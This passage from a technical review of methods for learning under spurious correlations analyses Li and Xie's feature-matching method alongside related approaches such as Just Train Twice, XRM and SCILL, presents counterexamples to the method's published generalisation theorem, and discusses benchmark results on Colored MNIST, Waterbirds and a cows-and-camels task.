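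3. Sort the images into two groups by the label that the first network predicts.
4. In each group, discard images at random from the more common true label until each true label makes up half.
5. Update the second network on the images that remain.

The second network is the finished classifier. The table shows step 4 for 1,000 digits at $p = 0.1$, assuming that the first network follows colour and nothing else:

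| Predicted label | True label | First network | Digits before | Digits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | 1 | right | 450 | 50 |
| 1 (red) | 0 | wrong | 50 | 50 |
| 0 (green) | 1 | wrong | 50 | 50 |
| 0 (green) | 0 | right | 450 | 50 |

Balancing raises the first network's errors from 10% of the data to 50%, so they count as much as its correct answers. More generally, if the network is wrong for a share $\varepsilon$ of a predicted group, balancing raises the weight of each error relative to each correct answer by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 9 here. Balancing on recorded colours would have given the same subsample of 200 digits.

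In their image experiments, Li and Xie use batches of 64 and subsample once they have at least 32 images in each predicted group. Groups this small contain few errors to match. A colour detector misclassifies 15% of the images in the two Colored MNIST training sets combined, so a group of 32 contains about five errors, and balancing keeps about ten of its images. If the error rate were 5%, about one group in five would contain no errors.

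### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also use a first network's errors to find the examples that need more weight. They train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$, and train a new network on the loss

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

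In practice, they include each error $\lambda$ times in the training data. With $\lambda = 9$, the coloured digits would have the same proportions as after FMI. But the practitioner has to choose a single $\lambda$ for all errors, whereas FMI's factor follows from the counts in each predicted group.

The difference matters when the groups are uneven, as in Waterbirds. Suppose a first network goes by the background alone. Its errors are then the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water. The table gives the share of waterbirds on each background under different treatments:

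| Background | Original data | $\lambda = 6$ | $\lambda = 62$ | FMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| land | 2% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| water | 85% | 49% | 8% | 50% |

No single $\lambda$ balances both backgrounds. The value that balances water leaves land as a strong clue, and the value that balances land makes water a strong clue for the wrong class.

Liu and colleagues' real error set was also less pure than this. The rates they report imply that it contained about 263 birds: 49 waterbirds on land, 70 landbirds on water, 139 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network got these wrong because only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds.

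The extra weight on those birds helped. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, but stayed at 86% when they swapped every bird in the set for a random one from the same group. The number of birds from each group therefore matters more than which images are in the set, and part of the method's benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the classes.

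The same errors would be a problem for FMI. Balancing each predicted group would keep about 524 birds, and the background would still match the label for about 76% of them, down from the original 95% but well above the 50% that balancing on the true background would give.

On four benchmarks, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, but by only 0.6 points over the better-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues. The method also needs group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled birds was enough to avoid this drop, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

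They also tried updating the error set during the second stage, using the errors of the network being trained. Updating it every 10 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%. FMI changes its selection continually, but always uses the errors of the separate first network.

### What the first network should learn

FMI works as intended only if the first network uses the spurious feature, does not use the true feature, and does not memorise the labels. Li and Xie assume the first condition, and their generalisation theorem depends on it.

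The first two requirements are easiest to see together. Suppose the first network follows shape for some of the coloured digits, perhaps the most legible ones, and colour for the rest. Suppose also that legibility has nothing to do with colour or label noise. At $p = 0.1$, balancing then has these effects:

| Digits for which the first network follows shape | Colour matches label after balancing | Shape matches label after balancing |
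|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 20% | 66% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the first network has already learned the right rule, and its only errors are the digits with flipped labels. Balancing gives these mislabelled digits half of the total weight, which removes the association between shape and label and leaves colour as the only feature that predicts the label. The second network in FMI would therefore learn colour and score about 10% on the test set, much worse than the first.

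The rows in between show that even a small contribution from shape makes balancing much less effective. Once the first network follows shape for more than about 17% of the digits, colour is again the better single clue. This happens because shape and colour conflict for relatively few digits, and balancing relies on those digits. Each time the network correctly follows shape on one of them, it makes one fewer error that could count against colour.

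Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tested this dependence with a method that also starts from an ERM model. They controlled whether ERM learned shape or colour by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, ERM learned colour, and their method did at least as well as Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which was given the true environments. Below 10%, ERM learned shape, and their method failed while plain ERM did well. When they replaced the ERM model with a hand-coded colour detector, their method worked at every noise level.

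The training data alone do not determine which feature the first network should learn. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, compared two versions of Colored MNIST whose pooled training data are indistinguishable. Shape remains reliable at test time in the first version, and colour does in the second. Their method, which treats the feature that networks learn fastest as spurious, scored 71% in the first version and 57% in the second, while ERM scored 37% and 85%. This is why Li and Xie's test for whether a learned feature is spurious requires images from another environment.

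### Making the first network worse on purpose

In practice, the first network often uses both features. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an ordinary network classifies about 60% of the smallest Waterbirds group correctly. Sorting birds by its errors would split that group across both sets, and the spurious correlation would not be clear in either. The ideal first network would misclassify every bird on an unusual background and no others.

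Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), pushes networks in that direction. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. For every image, the network that did not train on it makes a prediction. The algorithm then replaces the image's label with that prediction, with a probability that grows with the network's confidence $p$. For two classes this probability is $2p - 1$, so a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8. Since both networks tend to make confident mistakes on the same exceptions, the labels of those exceptions change, and the spurious rule fits the new labels better. At the end, the algorithm puts every image that either network gets wrong in one group and all other images in the other.

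Group DRO with these inferred groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, against 86.5% with human annotations. Averaged over the four usual benchmarks, it reached 80.4% with inferred groups and 80.5% with annotated ones. Subsampling, which is closer to what FMI does, benefited less from the inferred groups, reaching 77.7% on Waterbirds against 87.1% with annotations, and 44.6% on CivilComments against 71.1%. Small mistakes in the groups may do more harm when the method discards most of the data.

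Other methods bias the first network by limiting it. Pezeshki and colleagues mention small networks, strong regularisation, short training and loss functions that favour easy examples. All of these assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the true one.

### Memorised labels

If a network has memorised every label, its predicted labels are identical to the true labels. Each predicted group then contains only one true label, so there is nothing to match. This is the overlap problem again, caused here by the network rather than the data.

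Partial memorisation also does harm. Suppose a colour-based network has memorised 90 of the 100 digits whose colour disagrees with their label. Only 10 errors remain, so FMI keeps 20 of the 1,000 digits. Colour matches the label for about 45% of them, which is close to balance, but 20 images are far too few to learn shape from. Just Train Twice would keep all the data but lose most of its correction. With $\lambda = 9$, colour would still match the label for 83% of the reweighted data.

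The result also depends on which errors remain. Among the 100 digits, shape agrees with the label for 75 and disagrees for 25. The 25 are probably harder to learn, since both features indicate the wrong label. If they are the only errors left, shape matches the label for 38% of the balanced digits, so the second network would learn to predict the opposite of what shape, the true feature, indicates.

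Error-based methods therefore depend on when the first network stops training. Liu and colleagues got good results on Waterbirds with 40 to 60 epochs and worse ones with fewer or more. Pezeshki and colleagues report that earlier methods reached 79% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with exactly the right stopping time and 68% without early stopping. Finding that time usually requires a validation set with group labels, which these methods are largely meant to avoid. XRM avoids the problem because it evaluates each image with a network that has not trained on it.

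Memorisation may also explain a result that Li and Xie report in their appendix without giving a reason. When they trained both networks together for 5,000 steps, FMI reached 57.9% in the Colored MNIST environment with reversed colours. When they instead trained the first network for 5,000 steps, froze it, and then trained the second for another 5,000, FMI reached only 22.5%. In joint training, the second network also learns from batches that the first network sorted early on, before it had much time to memorise exceptions.

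*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* offers a way to find the exceptions after memorisation. It blurs each training image and flags those for which the fully trained network's prediction changes. Blurring preserves a background's colours and coarse layout but destroys the fine detail that the network may have used to memorise individual birds. On Waterbirds, the method flagged about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The usual combinations still made up 293 of the 462 flagged birds because they are so much more common. The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset.

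Another option is to replace errors with a measure of the model's uncertainty, as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) does. This does not require the model to be wrong about the exceptions, but it assumes that uncertainty is related to the spurious feature.

### Inferring environments and strata

Creager and colleagues use the first network to construct environments for a method such as IRM. They keep the network fixed and look for the division of the training data into two environments, $e_1$ and $e_2$, that most strongly violates the condition

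$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat f, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat f, e_2].$$

Each image has a probability of belonging to $e_1$, which gradient steps adjust. If the first network follows colour alone, the most extreme division puts all the images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Red images then all have label 1 in one environment and label 0 in the other. The first network classifies one environment correctly and the other incorrectly, so the method starts from the same information as FMI. The second stage penalises a classifier whose features relate to the label differently in the two environments, rather than balancing the data.

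On Colored MNIST, this reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. Creager and colleagues prove that the division by agreement is the most extreme one when the first network uses only the spurious feature, but they have no such guarantee when it uses both features.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, found that the balance of labels can differ between such environments. On MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. The same sentence pair is then more likely to have a given label in one environment than in the other, so the penalty would discourage even a classifier that uses only the true feature.

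Their alternative, called SCILL, is the closest precursor of FMI in this literature. It sorts the training data by the first network's predicted probability instead of its yes/no answer. Within each stratum, a t-test checks whether examples with different labels still receive different predictions. If they do, the algorithm splits the stratum at the median and tests again. Each example in the resulting stratum $g$ then gets the weight

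$$w_g(y) = \frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y \mid g)},$$

which has the same form as the balancing weight for a labelled feature, with the stratum in place of $Z$. Finally, SCILL trains the second network with these weights and a penalty for differences between strata.

Strata can preserve distinctions that a yes/no prediction loses, such as the dark and light shades in the earlier example. FMI is simpler, since it needs neither the tests nor the penalty.

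Chen and colleagues prove that the best classifier under SCILL does not depend on the spurious feature if the first network uses only that feature and predicts the label from it as well as possible. They also assume that the true and spurious features are independent given the label, which holds in graphs B and C. In an experiment on digits with two spurious features and 25% label noise, SCILL reached 67.5% test accuracy and environment inference reached 63.6%, both with the IRM penalty. Without the balancing weights, SCILL fell to 53.5%, about the same as ERM, even though it still used the strata and the penalty.

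### Clustering in feature space

Groups can also come from the network's internal features, the numbers that its last layer combines into an answer. GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, clusters examples by these features and passes the clusters to Group DRO. *UNMASK* (2026) criticises the clusters as hard to interpret, because they are numbered but have no description of what their members share. GEORGE also assumes that examples with the same spurious feature lie close together. A cluster could instead correspond to a breed of bird or a camera angle, and balancing on it would then be useless or would remove part of the true feature. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), which also uses no group labels, outperformed GEORGE on almost every benchmark.

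*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2025) uses a simpler rule. It computes the average features of each class, called the centroid, and looks for images that lie closer to another class's centroid than to their own. If most circles are red and most stars are purple, a network that relies on colour will place a purple circle near the stars.

Their theory uses two classes, coded $y = \pm 1$, and a spurious feature $a = \pm 1$ that agrees with $y$ with probability $\rho$. The features of an image are $(Ba,\, y,\, \text{noise})$, where $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the true one. The class centroids are then $\pm((2\rho - 1)B,\, 1)$, with zeros for the noise. An exception from the class $y = 1$ lies at $(-B, 1)$, apart from noise, and is closer to the wrong centroid exactly when

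$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

If $\rho = 0.9$, a strength of 1.12 is enough, but $\rho = 0.6$ requires 2.24. When the spurious feature is weaker than required, the rule finds no exceptions and the method leaves the class uncorrected. Li and colleagues name weak biases as the method's main limitation. Their model also has no label noise. A mislabelled image would lie near the wrong centroid even if the network used only the true feature, so the rule can confuse mislabelled images with exceptions, as FMI can.

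Once the method has found the exceptions in a class, it averages their centroid with the centroid of the other images, giving both equal weight. The spurious parts, $B$ and $-B$, cancel, and the true part remains. The method then rescales the features to move each image towards the corrected centroid of its class, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of exceptions and other images.

Li and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA without any group labels. When they assigned images to the two groups at random, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%, little better than the 72.6% for ERM, so the improvement depends on finding the right groups. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% with ERM, 60.4% with Just Train Twice and 70.2% with their method, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO, which had the group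 labels.

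## The generalisation theorem for feature matching and its assumptions

Li and Xie support FMI with a theorem that any classifier with the lowest risk on the balanced data also has the lowest possible worst-case risk (the highest error rate over all environments). As published, the theorem is false, and there are counterexamples for both causal graphs it covers. Its conclusion still holds in some useful cases, including Colored MNIST, but proving it requires a different argument.

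### The statement

Write $R^Q(f)$ for the risk of a classifier $f$ on the data that FMI has balanced, and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of environments. Theorem 1 states that if $f$ minimises $R^Q$, then

$$\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f) = \min_{g}\, \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(g).$$

The theorem has four assumptions. Here $T$ and $Z$ are vectors, so each can consist of several numbers.

1. **ERM learns the spurious feature.** The classifier with the lowest risk on the training distribution depends on $Z$ only.
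2. **The labels follow a linear rule with constant noise.** The label is $Y = \mathbb{1}[w \cdot T \ge 0] \oplus N$. The noise $N$ is 1 with probability $q < \tfrac12$, in which case the symbol $\oplus$ means that it flips the label. It is independent of $T$, and $q$ is the same in every environment. The input is $X = S(Z,T)$ for an invertible map $S$.
3. **The environments include all interventions** on $T$ and $Z$.
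4. **The support is fixed and surrounds zero.** The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. The supports of $T$ and $Z$ each contain a circle centred at zero and are the same in every environment.

Li and Xie also restrict the theory to linear classifiers and to graphs without hidden variables. The theory therefore covers graph A ($Z \leftarrow T \rightarrow Y$) and graph B ($T \rightarrow Y \rightarrow Z$), but not graph C, the graph of the hospital example. Two of their three experiments use neural networks on images, where neither the classifier nor the map from features to pixels is linear.

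The assumption about ERM applies to the exact minimum of the risk with unlimited data. A network trained for a few thousand steps may be far from that minimum, which matters a great deal in graph A.

The assumption about environments makes the target very strict. The true rule, $\mathbb{1}[w \cdot T \ge 0]$, has risk $q$ in every environment because it errs exactly when the noise flips the label. Ahuja and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on invariance supplied much of this set-up, consider an environment in which all the data lie at a point where another classifier disagrees with the true rule. That classifier's error there is $1-q$, or 75% if $q$ is 25%. A classifier therefore has to agree with the true rule everywhere in the support to have the lowest worst-case risk.

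The last two assumptions conflict if taken literally, because fixing colour at one value is an intervention that shrinks the support of colour to a single point. The conflict disappears if the interventions instead put nearly all of the probability close to one point.

Assuming a fixed support is reasonable because Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if a gap separates the two classes in the training data and the true feature can later move into that gap. Many boundaries fit the training data equally well, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is right.

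### The published proof

The proof has four steps:

1. No linear classifier has an error below $q$ in any environment.
2. A classifier that reaches $q$ must agree with the true rule everywhere in the support.
3. In the balanced data, $Z$ is independent of $Y$, and therefore of $T$. Every value of $Z$ then occurs with every value of $T$, so the two features have a product support.
4. On a product support around zero, a linear classifier can agree with the true rule only if its weight on $Z$ is zero.

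If all four steps held, the classifier trained on balanced data would use only the true feature. The last step is sound apart from a small, easily repaired error. Each of the first three fails in at least one of the two graphs.

### An error rate below the noise rate

To prove the lower bound of $q$, Li and Xie split the data into the part where a classifier agrees with the true rule and the part where it doesn't. Let $a$ be the share of the data where they agree. The classifier errs on flipped labels in the first part and on unflipped labels in the second, so its risk should be

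$$a\,q + (1-a)(1-q) \;\ge\; q.$$

(The published version swaps $q$ and $1-q$.) The formula assumes that label noise is equally common in both parts. This requires the noise to be independent of $T$ and $Z$ jointly, but Li and Xie assume only that it is independent of $T$.

In graph B, the noise is not independent of $Z$, because the spurious feature depends on the final label. In Colored MNIST at $p = 0.1$, where $q$ is 25%, a colour detector agrees with the shape rule on 70% of the digits, so the formula gives an error of $0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 40\%$. The actual error is 10%, because 75% of the digits whose colour and shape conflict have flipped labels, compared with 3.6% of the others. Li and Xie's illustration of FMI also contradicts the bound, since they note in its caption that the colour classifier has a lower risk than one based on digit shape.

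Ahuja and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the two cases separately. When the noise is independent of both features, they prove the bound for every environment. When it is independent of the true feature only, they prove that the true rule has the lowest worst-case risk. For this they need just one environment in which the noise is independent of both features, since no classifier can have a risk below $q$ there. Li and Xie assume only independence from the true feature, to cover both graphs, but still claim the bound for every environment.

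### Graph A: the balanced data contain no signal

In graph A, the spurious feature depends only on the true feature and its own noise, so the label noise is independent of both. The lower bound holds, and any classifier that minimises the training risk agrees with the true rule on the training data. But the first predictor's output $\hat f$ then equals the true rule's output, even if it is computed from colour. Li and Xie acknowledge part of this when they remark that the spurious feature can reach the optimal risk because it depends on the true feature.

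Balancing the label against $\hat f$ therefore also balances it against the true rule. Suppose that all digits from 5 to 9 are red, all digits from 0 to 4 are green, and an annotator flips 25% of the labels at random. A colour detector is then one of the best classifiers for the training data. FMI treats 1,000 such digits as follows:

| Prediction and colour | Label | Digits before | Digits after |
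|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | 1 | 375 | 125 |
| 1 (red) | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 0 (green) | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 0 (green) | 0 | 375 | 125 |

After balancing, half of the labels are wrong for each shape and each colour. The noise was independent of everything else about the digits, so nothing in the images predicts the label any longer. Every classifier therefore has an error of exactly 50% on these data, so every classifier solves FMI's training problem. One such classifier reverses the true rule's answers and has an error of 75% in every environment, which contradicts the theorem.

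The example meets all four assumptions if shape and colour vary in degree, each takes both positive and negative values, and the two always have the same sign.

Without label noise, the first predictor makes no errors at all. FMI then has nothing to match, and the balanced distribution does not exist.

The proof has another problem in graph A. It requires every value of $Z$ to occur with every value of $T$ in the balanced data. Subsampling cannot add combinations, so the training data must already contain them all. But then the proof's reasoning also applies to the training data and shows that the best classifier puts no weight on $Z$, which contradicts the assumption that ERM learns the spurious feature. Ahuja and colleagues prove a similar result. If the noise is independent of both features and the training data cover all combinations that can occur later, exact ERM already has the lowest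 possible worst-case risk, given some further conditions on the features.

### Graph B: a yes/no prediction is too coarse

FMI makes the label independent of $\hat f$, but Li and Xie's proof requires the label to be independent of $Z$. They write that this holds "by definition". It does if $Z$ has only two values, such as red and green. If colour has several shades, a yes/no prediction is generally not a balancing score, so the label can still depend on the shade.

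This is enough to make the theorem fail in graph B. Suppose $T$ is a single number spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and the label noise is 25%. Colour is also a single number, positive for red and negative for green, with dark shades at 1 and $-1$ and light shades within 0.1 of zero.

| Shade | Before (label 1 / label 0) | After FMI (label 1 / label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| dark red | 245 / 5 | 30 / 5 |
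| light red | 200 / 50 | 25 / 50 |
| light green | 50 / 200 | 50 / 25 |
| dark green | 5 / 245 | 5 / 30 |

Colour predicts the label correctly 98% of the time when the shade is dark and 80% when it is light, while shape is correct 75% of the time. The best classifier for the training data therefore uses only whether an example is red or green, which satisfies the theorem's assumption that it ignores shape. After balancing, red or green alone no longer predicts the label, but dark red is still associated with label 1 and dark green with label 0.

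The true rule has an error of 25% on the balanced data. A linear rule that predicts label 1 whenever $T + Z$ is positive has an error of 23%, because it follows colour for the dark shades and shape for nearly all of the light ones. No linear rule that ignores colour has an error below 25%, so every solution to FMI's training problem uses colour. Assigning the colours at random, while keeping each shade as common as before, would raise the error of the $T + Z$ rule to 38%. The rule would almost always be wrong in an environment where almost every digit is dark and has the wrong colour for its label.

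### Independence from the label and from the true feature

Even if the label $Y$ is independent of all of $Z$, the true feature $T$ may not be. Li and Xie argue that since $Y$ is a noisy function of $T$, a $Z$ that is independent of $Y$ must also be independent of $T$. But $Y$ depends only on which side of the boundary $T$ lies, so $Z$ can be related to other aspects of $T$ without being related to $Y$.

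For example, let $T$ consist of two independent standard normal variables, $T_1$ and $T_2$. The label depends on the sign of $T_1 + T_2$, and $Z = T_1 - T_2$. The sum and the difference are independent, so $Z$ is independent of the label even though $T$ determines $Z$. On these data, $Z + 2T_2$ equals $T_1 + T_2$, so a classifier that uses the sign of $Z + 2T_2$ makes the same predictions as the true rule. If an intervention changes $Z$, the predictions can differ.

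Label noise in graph A causes a similar problem, since the earlier calculation for noisy labels showed that balancing can leave shape and colour closely associated. The inference is correct in graph B because the only connection between $T$ and $Z$ runs through the label, so if balancing makes $Z$ independent of the label, it also makes $Z$ independent of $T$.

### Why the spurious weight must be zero

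Suppose the features do have a product support that surrounds zero. Write the classifier's score as $\Phi_T \cdot T + \Phi_Z \cdot Z$. To agree with the true rule, it must satisfy

$$(\Phi_T \cdot t + \Phi_Z \cdot z)\,(w \cdot t) \ge 0$$

for every $t$ and $z$ in the support. If $\Phi_Z$ is not zero, choose $t$ just on the positive side of the true boundary and close to zero, so that $\Phi_T \cdot t$ is tiny. Then choose a $z$ that makes $\Phi_Z \cdot z$ negative and larger in size. The score is now negative although the true rule gives 1, so the classifier disagrees with the true rule. With weights of 1 on shape and 0.01 on colour, for example, $t = 0.001$ and $z = -1$ give a score of $-0.009$.

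Li and Xie pick a different point for the contradiction, which can lie outside the support when the weight on $Z$ is small. Moving $t$ closer to the boundary solves this.

The argument depends on examples arbitrarily close to the boundary. If $|w \cdot t|$ is always at least $c$ and the size of $z$ never exceeds $M$, adding a spurious weight smaller than $c/M$ to the true rule doesn't change its predictions. Ahuja and colleagues use this fact to show that ERM can keep some spurious weight without increasing its training error. The weight causes no errors while $z$ stays within its old range, but it can cause them in an environment with larger values of $z$.

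### Graph B with a fully balanced feature

For graph B, a different argument establishes the theorem's conclusion if the first predictor follows the spurious feature alone and its output is a balancing score for that feature. Colored MNIST satisfies both conditions with unlimited data, because the most accurate classifier at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$ follows colour, and colour has only two values.

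Balancing then makes colour independent of the label, so the conditional-independence argument of Makar and colleagues applies, and the most accurate predictor on the balanced data uses shape alone. Unlike the published proof, this argument does not require linear classifiers or feature values close to zero.

FMI also gives both labels equal weight, which can change the best prediction if the label noise differs between shapes. But the theorem assumes constant noise, and this rules out the problem. Let $\pi$ be the original share of label 1. On the positive side of the true boundary, the odds of label 1 after balancing are

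$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

They exceed 1 whenever $\pi$ is below $1-q$. With constant noise, $\pi$ is a weighted average of $1-q$ and $q$, so it is always below $1-q$ if both shapes occur. The same reasoning works on the negative side. Suppose 10% of the digits are from 5 to 9 and the noise is 25%. Label 1 then makes up 30% of the data. After balancing, its probability is 87.5% for a digit from 5 to 9 and 43.75% for a digit from 0 to 4, so the best yes/no answers stay the same.

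Two other proofs reach a similar conclusion for probability estimates. Wang and colleagues consider environments that share the same $P(X \mid Y,Z)$ and write the log loss of the best balanced predictor as

$$L^e = L^e_{\text{prior}} - \mathbb{E}^e\!\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(X \mid Y,Z)\,\|\,Q(X \mid Z)\big)\right].$$

Here $L^e_{\text{prior}}$ is the loss from ignoring the image and assigning each label a probability equal to its share of the balanced data. With two equally common labels, this loss is 0.69. The KL term measures how much images with the same colour differ between labels. It is never negative, so the balanced predictor's loss is at most 0.69 in each of these environments.

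This guarantee does not hold for predictors fitted to unbalanced data. On Colored MNIST, the best probabilities from colour and shape at $p = 0.1$ have a log loss of 1.70 when tested at $p = 0.9$, while the best probabilities from shape alone have a log loss of 0.56 in both environments.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a similar worst-case result and states its conditions explicitly. In the balanced data, the spurious feature must add no information about the label beyond what the image provides, which is true if one can read the colour off the image. Every predictor fitted to an environment where the label and spurious feature are dependent must also do worse in some other environment than predicting the label frequencies, as the predictor with a loss of 1.70 does.

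*Beyond Invariance* (2022) connects these results with worst-group accuracy when the feature is purely spurious and the labels are equally common. In this case, some predictor is optimal on the balanced data and has the same risk in every environment, and its outputs are independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. It therefore has equal risk in groups that share a label. For example, the shape rule on Colored MNIST has an error of 25% in all four combinations of label and colour.

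None of these proofs covers label noise in graph A. In that case, intervening on colour changes which shapes go with a given label and colour, so $P(X \mid Y,Z)$ does not stay fixed.

### Graph A without label noise

FMI can still work in graph A if the labels have no noise and the first network does not reach the exact minimum. The cow and camel task in one of Li and Xie's experiments is built this way. The animal determines the label, but its features are multiplied by 0.01 and those of the background by 1. The background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of examples, depending on the environment.

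A simplified version shows why the first network prefers the background. Code the label as $y = \pm 1$, let $t = 0.01y$ and $z = \pm 1$, and let $z$ match $y$ 95% of the time. The classifier's score is $at + bz$. If training on the log loss starts from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[yt] = 0.005 \quad\text{for } a, \qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[yz] = 0.45 \quad\text{for } b.$$

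After this step, the background contributes 9,000 times as much to the score as the animal does. The network therefore predicts the label from the background and misclassifies exactly the 5% of examples that show an animal on unusual ground.

FMI uses these errors to balance the data, so that $\mathbb{E}[yz] = 0$. The first step for the second network still increases $a$, but $b$ stays at zero throughout training because the background is independent of both the label and the animal. With unlimited data, the second network uses only the animal and classifies every example correctly.

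This result is weaker than the theorem, which covers every minimiser of the balanced risk. In the simplified task, a gap separates the two animals, so a classifier that puts some weight on the background could also classify every example correctly. The result therefore depends on using gradient descent and on its starting point.

It also depends on when the first network stops training. A network that reached the exact minimum would make no errors, so FMI would have nothing to match. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate how slowly training can approach that minimum, using a two-feature example in which the spurious feature is right 90% of the time and has the same scale as the true one. They compare ERM with a version that adds a penalty on the variance of the output. When the penalised version has reduced the ratio of spurious to true weight to 0.001, the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

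Even a little label noise weakens this use of FMI, because balancing gives extra weight to mislabelled images. If 5% of the animals stand on unusual ground and an annotator mislabels 5% of all images at random, the label matches the animal in only 75% of the balanced data, down from 95% before balancing.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) identifies the same weakness in methods that select examples with a proxy model and calls it especially severe under label noise. Its method instead computes the weights from a limited number of group labels in a validation set.

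## Experiments with feature matching and a test of what was learned

In Li and Xie's tests, FMI made no errors on the cow and camel task and came second on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, it beat every other method tested when colour was the stronger clue in training, but it did worse than guessing in another setting.

### Cows and camels

The cow and camel task is one of six small problems introduced in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) to check whether a method ignores spurious features. Each example has ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background. The animal numbers average 0.01 for a cow and −0.01 for a camel, while the background numbers average 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label is 1 if the animal numbers have a positive sum, so there is no label noise. A classifier that uses only the animal needs very large weights,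 which are hard to reach with gradient descent. A second version of the task rotates the ten numbers, so that every input mixes animal and background.

The test data have the backgrounds shuffled among the examples, which makes them independent of the animals. Li and Xie generated 1,000 examples at a time, trained for 10,000 steps and averaged over ten random datasets. The table gives their test errors for the unrotated version, next to the error that one would expect from a rule that uses only the background:

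| Share of cows | Background matches animal in training | Background rule (calculated) | IRM | ERM | FMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 43% | 43% | 39% | 0% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 70% | 99% | 42% | 41% | 38% | 0% |

IRM's errors are almost exactly those of the background rule. They are 41% and 43%, rather than 50%, only because the numbers of cows and camels are unequal. When 70% of the animals are cows, about 70% of the backgrounds are grass, so animal and background often agree even after shuffling. Two other methods for learning from several environments, ANDMask and IGA, had nearly the same errors as IRM. ERM did slightly better, so it must have used the animal a little. In the rotated version it lost this advantage, and the other four methods all had errors between 43% and 49%, while FMI still had none.

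Aubin and colleagues also defined an oracle to show the best achievable result. The oracle is ordinary ERM, but the backgrounds are shuffled in its training data too. Shuffling amounts to a perfect, stochastic intervention on the background, so the oracle is the experiment that FMI is supposed to emulate. FMI and the oracle both had an error of 0.00, which is the most direct evidence for Li and Xie's claim.

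However, the task suits FMI unusually well. It follows graph A but has no label noise, and the background is so much stronger than the animal that the first network mainly misclassifies animals on unusual ground. These make up only 3% of the examples on average, so matching keeps about 60 out of every 1,000. Those 60 are enough because the animal numbers separate the two classes perfectly.

Li and Xie did not report results for the other problems in the collection, and FMI would have trouble with them. One problem is to predict a continuous quantity, so there are no classes to match. In another, the spurious features alone can separate the classes without error during training. If the first network did this, FMI would have no errors to balance.

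*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) had already reported oracle-level results on both versions of the cow and camel task, using another method and a small number of training environments. FMI's advantage over that method is that it does not need to know which environment an example came from.

### Three versions of Colored MNIST

For the image experiments, Li and Xie used DomainBed, a software testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built to compare methods under equal conditions. It takes the three environments of Colored MNIST, where colour disagrees with the label at a rate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9, and uses each in turn for testing and the other two for training. Li and Xie ran each method ten times (IGA eight times). Their main results are these test accuracies:

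| Method | Test on 0.1 | Test on 0.2 | Test on 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% | 37.7% |
| IRM | 47.0% | 53.0% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| IGA | 45.2% | 50.0% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 29.0% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| FMI | 27.0% | 47.5% | 57.9% | 44.1% |

FMI has the highest average accuracy of the 14 methods compared, entirely because of its result on environment 0.9. On environment 0.1, it has the lowest accuracy of all, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

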